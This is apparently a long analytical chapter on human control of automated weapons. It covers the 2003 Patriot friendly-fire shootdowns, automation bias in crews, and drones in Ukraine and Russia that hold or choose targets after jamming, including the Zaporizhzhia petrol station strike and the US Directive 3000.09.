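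In Iraq in 2003, the computer's classification of a target also determined which rules applied. Patriot batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. A battery commander told FlightGlobal that crews couldn't engage an unidentified aircraft in a safe corridor even if its IFF had failed. A friendly aircraft was therefore fairly safe unless the computer labelled it a missile, in which case the rules no longer protected it and the Patriot crew had reason to think they were about to die.

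Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it launches a missile only after an operator approves, and in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, which many of the homing weapons in earlier sections do not allow.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes that full automation suited Safeguard because it was meant for nuclear war, when people would tolerate very high risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there may also be friendly aircraft. Early studies found that its software handled ambiguous cases badly, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

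That restriction gave way in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews needed automatic fire against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because an engagement was too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper and says he "got nowhere".

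Hawley (2007) wrote in an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, that developers and users reached the position of 2003 "by degrees", as upgrades turned operators into supervisors. He later called the automatic mode a significant jump. The two descriptions are compatible because engineers supplied the capability in one step, and the Army then widened its use over nearly twenty years without changing training much.

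### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

Shortly before three in the morning, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired, hitting the Tornado and killing both airmen instantly.

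The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, as summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). US Central Command agreed that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

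The board blamed a combination of faults, several of which predated the flight. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

A working IFF reply would have prevented the classification. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

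The battery could also have used an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered an unencrypted challenge either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was on its way home. The ministry uses the word "autonomously" to describe this isolation. By the ministry's account, the crew launched the missile, so a person made the final decision, based on a computer's label and an unanswered radio signal.

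Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The ministry says about one minute and Hawley says less than ten seconds, though they may be measuring different parts of the engagement. The ministry's figure is probably the better guide to how long the crew could have waited, because the British board shared evidence with the American investigators and had statements from witnesses on both sides. The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

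### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also identified the jet as a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery. The command centre ordered the launch of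 two missiles, which killed White.

Hawley's account differs in two ways. First, he says that the command centre's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The director either did not know this or forgot. The precaution that units had adopted after the first shootdown helped to cause the second, because it gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire.

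The second difference is in what the radar had detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says that no ballistic missile was there. The battery fired a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker near the end of the flight. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft. If this is right, the accident combined both ways of losing control over the target, because a ground computer reported a threat that did not exist and the seeker then picked a real aircraft.

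Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, says in the investigation *Blue On Blue* that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. That may explain why the accounts remain hard to reconcile.

Central Command found that the matching reports had made everyone more confident. The operators' reasoning would have been sound if the reports had been independent. Suppose two radars each show a convincing false missile once in every 1,000 tracks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same track only once in a million. If one source of interference affects both radars, they may both be wrong nearly once in 1,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence. The operators had no quick way to tell which case they were in.

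Riggs, relying on unnamed sources, says the crew could have pressed one tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone looked. Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time. Its computer labelled the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile, but its officers examined the flight data and held fire despite orders to launch. If the sources are right, trained people could recognise the mistake when they had enough time to check the data.

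The Army also had warnings before the invasion. Riggs's team saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post in Kuwait shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report says that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

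Investigators did not settle who was to blame. The inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. He thought this unfair because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army taught them.

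### Why the crews believed the computer

The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the war's main phase, against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, and called this a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy objects. At such a ratio, even a very accurate system can produce about as many false alarms as correct detections. If the computer mislabelled just one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, there would be about eight false missiles, and a missile symbol on an operator's screen would have only about a 50% chance of being real.

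The actual rate was probably worse, since Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. With 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, about 4% of the symbols would be genuine. This is simplified, because several batteries could track one missile and crews learned to dismiss some false tracks. But it shows why a rule of trusting the computer could work in a drill and fail in Iraq. In a typical drill, an instructor creates the symbol to represent an enemy missile, so trusting it is correct. According to Riggs, Raytheon's trainer said he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice.

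The Army asked Hawley's team at its research laboratory to look into the shootdowns. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley blames "automation bias", meaning unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People with this bias check less and accept the machine's recommendation without looking for contrary evidence. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to catch the errors, without testing whether people could do that job, so Hawley does not see the bias mainly as a personal failing.

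The job is hard even for a skilled crew. The general who requested the study described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone who mostly watches a screen is slower to notice trouble than someone who controls the system, and needs time to work out what is happening before taking over. Over months, operators also lose skills they no longer practise. They then have to intervene in the unusual cases that routine work has not prepared them for.

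The Army had made this worse after 1991 by using less experienced Patriot crews and training them less. Its own board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person at the controls has the authority to stop it.

Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he had some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and that the system's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. The board put more weight on technical failures than Hawley did. The encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and air defence systems did not share data as well as planners assumed. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief,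 told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems in telling friend from foe.

### What changed and what lasted

The strictest change came within days of the F/A-18's loss, when the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot now needed specific approval from the Air Force. This gave the decision back to people, at a higher level than before, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask for approval and get it. Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

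Other changes followed over several years:

| Change | What it was meant to do | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force approval for each shot | Stop isolated crews from firing on a wrong label | Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017 |
| A setting called Weapon Safe | Make an operator consent to each engagement, without putting launchers on standby | The Army added it to the system |
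| Satellite radio links and new classification software | Give crews a wider picture and more accurate labels | Friendly-fire errors still occurred in tests |
| Training with misleading tracks | Teach crews to question the computer | The Army adopted it in part, with little extra training time |
| British IFF checks after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure | Tell aircrews when their IFF has stopped working | Britain was putting these into effect in 2004 |

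The points about radio links and software come from the U.S. Army's December 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, which called Patriot a success because it had destroyed all nine missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Both agreed that the system had protected coalition troops, which is why nobody seriously proposed withdrawing it.

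An operational test in 2006 gave an early indication of how well the remedies worked. The Army Research Laboratory reported that soldiers preparing for the test completed their training events but did not meet the performance goals. Hawley writes that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were "all-too-frequent" during the test. It also included a trial of a larger command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in the truck.

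Hawley's team then ran a demonstration course that used expert instructors and deliberate practice on difficult cases. The results were good, and units could then buy the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. At about that time, according to Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's testing chief found that operating Patriot took more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army now accepted that the computer could be wrong but still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

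The changes that lasted best were restrictions on when a battery could fire. A rule or software setting stays in place when a crew moves on, whereas expertise has to be rebuilt with each new crew. The Army kept the restrictions but was much less willing to pay for expertise.

Recent shootdowns do not yet show whether the remedies would work in a large war. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*), but the ship was not using Patriot. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es during the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

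Accounts conflict over what shot down three American F-15s over Kuwait. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports that a fighter fired the missiles. President Trump said that Patriots did, according to MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait*. If he is right, this would be the most serious known failure of Patriot identification since 2003, though the crew would have been Kuwaiti.

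### Does speed leave any alternative?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined the Patriot cases alongside other air defence failures. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 countries have operated, and traced how successive upgrades had added automation. They also used each system's response time, and the number of targets it could track or engage at once, as rough indicators of how much a person could control. They then studied four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly military aircraft.

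Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, a role that is small but "impossibly complex". They argue that meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, to know what is happening nearby, and to be able to question the system's choice. The 2003 crews fell short on each requirement. The tactical director apparently did not realise that readying a launcher would fire it, the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a picture of the airspace, and the crew that shot down the F/A-18 launched before checking its speed. Bode and Watts say that such failures led to tactical changes but no wider reassessment of whether to keep adding automation. They treat this as part of a general lowering of standards for human control.

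The catalogue is good evidence of what these systems can do but weaker evidence of how often operators fail, because the detailed cases are all disasters. When a crew correctly refuses to fire, nothing is shot down and there may never be an inquiry. We know about the battery that did not fire on the second F/A-18 only because soldiers talked to a reporter.

Some campaigners against autonomous weapons have been less worried about air defence. Bode and Watts quote the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as saying that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful control, partly because they target munitions and not people. The Patriot shootdowns expose a weakness in that argument. Both crews fired at aircraft that they believed were munitions, and three people died.

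The main objection to slowing these systems down is that the threat is too fast. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that given the speeds involved "there's no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* quotes a think tank's proposal to shoot down most incoming missiles between 10 and 40 nautical miles away and let machines make the decisions. A missile flying at one kilometre a second would cross that band in about 56 seconds. In a raid by dozens of missiles, a crew that stopped to examine each one would let some through. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that mass missile attacks require a high level of automation and that too little trust in the system can also kill people.

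The objection is persuasive for such raids but does little to explain the Tornado shootdown. That crew had about a minute and faced one apparent missile, and the label would probably have been corrected if they had waited. Narrower criteria, a working data link and a return route that took account of the Patriot batteries would also have reduced the risk without slowing the engagement. The need for speed is a better defence of the crew that shot down the F/A-18, who believed that a missile, possibly with a chemical warhead, was seconds from hitting them. Even so, the Army could have warned them about the false tracks in Jordan.

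Weapon Safe lets an army reserve automatic fire for mass raids and require an operator's consent the rest of the time. Someone still has to choose the right setting before the attack begins, and everyone who gives orders to the batteries has to know which setting is on.

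## Drones with onboard target recognition in Ukraine and Russia

Patriot crews relied on a computer because incoming missiles left them little time. Drone pilots in Ukraine have handed decisions to their drones mainly because of jamming. A jammer drowns out a drone's radio link with a stronger signal on the same frequency. Both armies place jammers beside the things they most want to protect, so pilots often lose contact with their drones in the last seconds of an attack.

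The typical drone is a first-person-view (FPV) quadcopter, a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends live video to a pilot, who flies it into the target. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. While the link to the drone works, the pilot makes all five decisions in a strike and can turn the drone away at the last moment. Early FPV drones therefore gave pilots more control than crews had over an Exocet or a HARM, but engineers have since taken some of that control away.

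They did this in steps, though the steps overlap and one drone may be capable of several:

| Step | What changes | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot flies the drone to impact | Nothing | All five decisions |
| The drone holds a target that the pilot has marked | Nobody can call off the attack once the link fails | What kind of thing to attack, which object, when and where |
| Software proposes targets | The software does part of the searching, which affects what the pilot notices | Whether to attack each proposed target |
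| The drone picks a target itself | Sensor readings settle which object it attacks and when, and nobody can call it off without a link | What kinds of object to attack, and where the drone searches |

### Holding a target after the link fails

Manufacturers told CSIS that a Ukrainian kit called VGI-9 was among the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on, and the drone then flies the final approach by itself. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course during the approach. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module that costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the chosen truck, and the software follows the truck.

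This works much like lock-on before launch, except that the drone is already in the air. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could also pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive.

How long a drone flies without a link to its pilot depends on the jammer's range. Russian portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the pilot loses the ability to call off the attack only for those last seconds. Long-range jammers may cut the link much earlier. CSIS reports that software in combat now recognises targets from an average of one kilometre away, a flight of about 36 seconds at the same speed. If the link fails just after lock-on, the pilot can't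 call off the attack even if someone walks towards the target, and a person could cover some 50 metres on foot before the drone arrives.

The practice has spread. In August 2026, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) cited an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment who said drones could complete their missions after Russian jamming cut them off from their operators.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 quadcopter attack on airfields deep inside Russia, is harder to classify. Just Security says that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but that the drones could also identify and prioritise targets and keep flying without a signal. If an operator marked a row of bombers and the software chose which one to hit, part of the targeting decision had passed to the drone. An airfield is an unusually safe place to allow this, because few other things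 look like a bomber and civilians have little reason to be near one.

### How much terminal guidance improves hit rates

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones generally succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30 to 50%. Jamming, including by Ukraine's own jammers, is one reason. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, and hills and buildings block it. The CSIS study's summary gives success rates of around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it.

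The study behind those figures draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. Nobody measured the figures in a controlled trial. The study also defines success loosely, counting any drone that comes down within a "reasonable radius", which will probably hit a tank but may miss its weak points.

The study's headline claim, that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, fits only the top of its baseline range. Going from 20% to between 70 and 80% multiplies the success rate by three and a half to four. Starting from 10%, the rate would rise seven to eight times, and for a pilot who already hits half the time, it rises about one and a half times. The module therefore helps beginners most, which matters to an army that has to train many pilots quickly.

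The study's second claim is that a unit now needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. A success rate of 12% gives about eight drones, and 75% gives 1.3. The two claims are consistent, but the second may just restate the first.

The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. If 75% is the rate among drones that get close enough to lock on, and 60% of those launched get that far, the rate per launch would be 45%. That is much better than a beginner's rate but within the range of a skilled pilot without the module.

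Later figures don't settle the question. Kirichenko (2025), on the US Army War College's War Room website, says AI raises FPV accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%, but the starting figure is the rate for skilled pilots. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gave success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance. That is a best case for interceptor drones, which attack other aircraft, so it doesn't show a rise from 80% in attacks on vehicles and trenches. It also comes from a photo caption, with no indication of who measured it.

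Terminal guidance almost certainly helps, because the drone no longer needs a link at the point where the link is most likely to fail. How much it helps an average unit is uncertain.

### Software that proposes targets

Other modules also search for targets. The Ukrainian firm ZIR System makes one about the size of a bar of soap that detects infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, according to CSIS. It locks on from a kilometre away. The American company Skydio developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, then adapted it to find vehicles for military reconnaissance.

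At this step, people still approve the attack, but the software influences which objects they consider. A tired pilot may notice a tank under a net that they would otherwise have missed, or may pay less attention to anything the software hasn't flagged. The categories also don't show who is using a minivan, the same problem RAF crews had with Brimstone's radar.

According to the summary of the CSIS study, AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but the body of the study lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the things that confuse both algorithms and operators. Both are probably true at different times, because engineers retrain the software on new footage and each army then changes its disguises.

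Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that an operator's approval means much. He told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. The Patriot shootdowns partly support him, but those crews saw a symbol on a radar screen. An FPV pilot sees video of the object itself and can much more easily notice that a supposed armoured vehicle is a tractor.

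That advantage depends on the pilot knowing what to look for. CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, and welcomes this because it widens the pool of operators. But Hawley's work on Patriot suggests that a pilot who has never learned to fly an attack by hand may be less able to judge when to take over from the software.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half a per cent of the roughly two million drones it built that year. Two years later, pilots still usually flew manually until the last part of the attack, according to a Norwegian report from June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026). The report adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but that the military hardly wants it. The same month, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported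 that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cut off the operator. The two reports are compatible if the first describes what pilots usually do and the second describes what the drones can do.

Some drones may need only a change of setting to go from proposing a target to choosing it. The Ukrainian brigade Khartiia has described using Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Software helps the drone pick out, lock on to and hit a target, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). The maker of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter that recognises military equipment, said in 2023 that the drone had carried out attacks without a pilot on a small scale. This is a company's account of its own product, which is weaker evidence than a recovered drone or a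 strike with a recorded date.

### Reports of drones that choose

A 2021 report to the UN Security Council discussed the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, as an autonomous weapon against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous because it could attack without a data link to an operator. According to Just Security, its maker, STM, disputes that description and says that a person carries out its precision strikes. The lack of a data link doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because an operator may have marked the target before losing contact, as a Switchblade operator can. An investigator would also need to know who or what picked the target.

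Evidence about Russia's V2U, a small loitering munition, is stronger because Ukraine has captured several. Ukrainian military intelligence published details from the captured drones in June 2025. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* separates that account from Telegram posts by the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, and mentions signs that Russia had used the V2U since February. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) includes Beskrestnov's estimate of as many as 30 to 50 flights a day, along with the claim that the flights were training the drone's software. He had inspected recovered V2Us, but a count of flights across several parts of the front is much harder to verify than a list of components.

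Bondar's assessment changed as this evidence came in. Her 2025 study said that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Her evidence is that the V2U has a computer able to run recognition software but lacks the parts an operator would need to control it, and that V2Us in combat have reportedly flown through jamming, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate with one another. Her sources were public documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign military experts.

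The hardware is stronger evidence that the drone has no remote pilot than that it chooses its own target. A drone with no antenna might be flying to coordinates that somebody set before launch, using its camera only to navigate. The evidence for target selection is the drone's reported behaviour, and most of those reports come from the army under attack, so target selection is likely rather than proven.

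Ukraine has its own disputed case. In June 2026, Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no link to any operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

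Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology, so he was in a position to know what happened but also had a reason to promote it. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), he also said that it was a test and that Ukraine never used the method more widely. If he is right on both points, Ukraine had a working example of the last step in 2024 but did not expand its use, which is evidence against the idea that each step leads directly to the next.

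UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, but that the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The rules evidently allow experiments, since Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. In October 2026, Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reported that officials said people still decide on lethal force, and that developers warned autonomous weapons were getting closer.

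### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and drone experts think operators programmed the drone to fly to that station, then find and attack an object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

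Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Molniyas of this kind might evade conventional drone detectors, which work by picking up radio signals. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted.

Investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They found a small Nvidia computer inside that held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. That code is the most important evidence because it resolves the question the Kargu-2 reports left open. Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from the newspaper's photographs. But the photographs show modules from two other drones, and Meduza notes that the report doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The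 public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for information about that drone.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there, so the deaths were not a clear case of mistaken identity. People had sent the drone to a place where civilians buy fuel, and other people had trained it to look for propane tanks, so better recognition would have brought it to a tank of explosive gas. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at petrol pumps and tanks as well as at military recruitment centres, though nobody has established why.

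Operators had selected the petrol station, so the drone decided only which object there to hit. But the operators could no longer call off the attack. A pilot with a working link might have seen the student and turned away, though a pilot under orders to attack the station might not have.

Bode and Watts have proposed that weapons that select their own targets be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature. This rule fits the case better than a demand for more accurate software. It would allow an attack on a battle tank but not on a propane tank, even if the software could reliably recognise propane tanks. They would also prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it makes the results harder to predict and explain.

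Bondar told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Her April report had said that Russia kept using and adjusting the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had linked a particular death to a particular drone.

### Why so few errors are public

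At Beskrestnov's lower estimate of 30 V2U flights a day, there would be about 900 flights in a month. The public record of what such drones hit by mistake is tiny by comparison, so it is little help in estimating how often they make mistakes.

Part of the reason is that when a drone has no video link, the people who launched it don't see what it hit. Kokhanovskyy's colleagues had to send other drones to look. The explosion may also destroy the computer that investigators could have used to explain the attack. Those in Zaporizhzhia were fortunate that some of the drones had failed to explode.

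They were also lucky that the Russian module was not encrypted. Ukrainian firms encrypt their software, as CSIS recommends, so that Russia can't copy it from a captured drone. That encryption would also stop an outside investigator from learning what a Ukrainian drone had been trained to attack. If one hit a civilian car in occupied territory, Russian officials would control the wreckage and Ukrainian officials the code, and neither would have much reason to share.

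Even when investigators recover good wreckage, an error can look like an intended attack. Russian strikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, many of them with no recognition software involved. When a drone hits a minibus, an investigator must determine whether a pilot chose it, a pilot mistook it for something else, or the software selected it. Friendly losses are no easier to classify, because both armies use similar vehicles and jam their own drones. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 24 types of loitering munition from open sources, found that gaps in the data fundamentally limited what they could say about human control.

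Public evidence is sparse and one-sided. The best-documented case involves a Russian drone that Ukrainian specialists examined on Ukrainian territory. There is no equivalent public record for a Ukrainian drone, but that doesn't mean Ukraine's drones are more accurate.

### Does jamming make the last step necessary?

Jamming is a strong argument for letting a drone stay locked on a target that its pilot has already marked. Without that ability, a jammed drone often crashes or drifts out of control with live explosives on board. The pilot has at least seen the target the locked-on drone is about to hit, and may lose control for only seconds.

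Jamming is a weaker argument for letting the drone choose its target, because pilots can also fly a drone through a fibre-optic cable, much like the wire of a TOW missile. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the pilot keeps all five decisions until impact. The cable limits range and can snag, so it doesn't suit every mission. For deep strikes, Ukraine has put human effort into planning. An operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing the target and the flight minute by minute. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, but the final approach is mainly manual, even against a target 1,250 kilometres away. Officials would not explain how the link works at that distance.

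Other military reasons matter more at the last step. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot exposes nobody after launch. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its commanders want machines to replace soldiers wherever possible. These reasons don't depend on jamming, so better radio links would not remove the pressure to delegate.

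Kramer reports that some experts argue armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary shell hits whatever is below, while a drone with a camera can check its target first. That comparison is fair if the drone replaces a shell, but less so if it replaces an FPV pilot, who can also see the target and understands more of what is happening around it. Rights groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross object that machines would in effect be interpreting the laws of war.

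The objection that each step makes the next easier has solid technical support. A drone with terminal guidance already carries a camera and a computer, so adding target recognition may need only new software. The founder of The Fourth Law described to CSIS the company's five-stage route to full autonomy. The stages are, in order, guidance on the final approach, automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. According to the study, this is typical of how Ukrainian firms work. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes a similar progression in Russia, from terminal guidance modules to the V2U and then the Geran-4 of 2026, which, according to the article, detects and strikes targets on its own.

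The company, however, chose this course deliberately and published its five-stage plan. It stated its goal before most of the steps existed, and anyone who wanted to object could have done so then. An army that buys one inexpensive module at a time may still never discuss the whole plan, because each purchase solves an immediate problem. In October 2026, Maksym Savanevskyi, the company's communications director, discussed the future of autonomous drones with LB.ua under the translated headline "It is already impossible to stop development", and his employer profits if readers believe this. Ukraine's rule on verifying targets and its apparent decision not to repeat the 2024 test on a larger scale suggest that an army can have the technology for the last step and still decline to use it widely, at least while pilots with terminal guidance can do most of what it needs.

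## The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and the doctrine changes of 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify the target near the end of an attack, but the United States has no equivalent rule. American forces may build and use weapons that choose their own targets if senior officials approve them first. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, or Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for that approval. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Most homing weapons don't need this approval because they count as semi-autonomous, so the directive's effect depends heavily on how it defines that category. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision.

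### Which weapons need approval

The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group".

The semi-autonomous category is broad because it requires only that the operator choose the target or group of targets. The weapon's software may search for possible targets, track and identify them, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and choose when to fire. Missiles that lock on after launch also qualify, as long as their crews follow procedures meant to keep other objects out of the area where the seeker can acquire a target.

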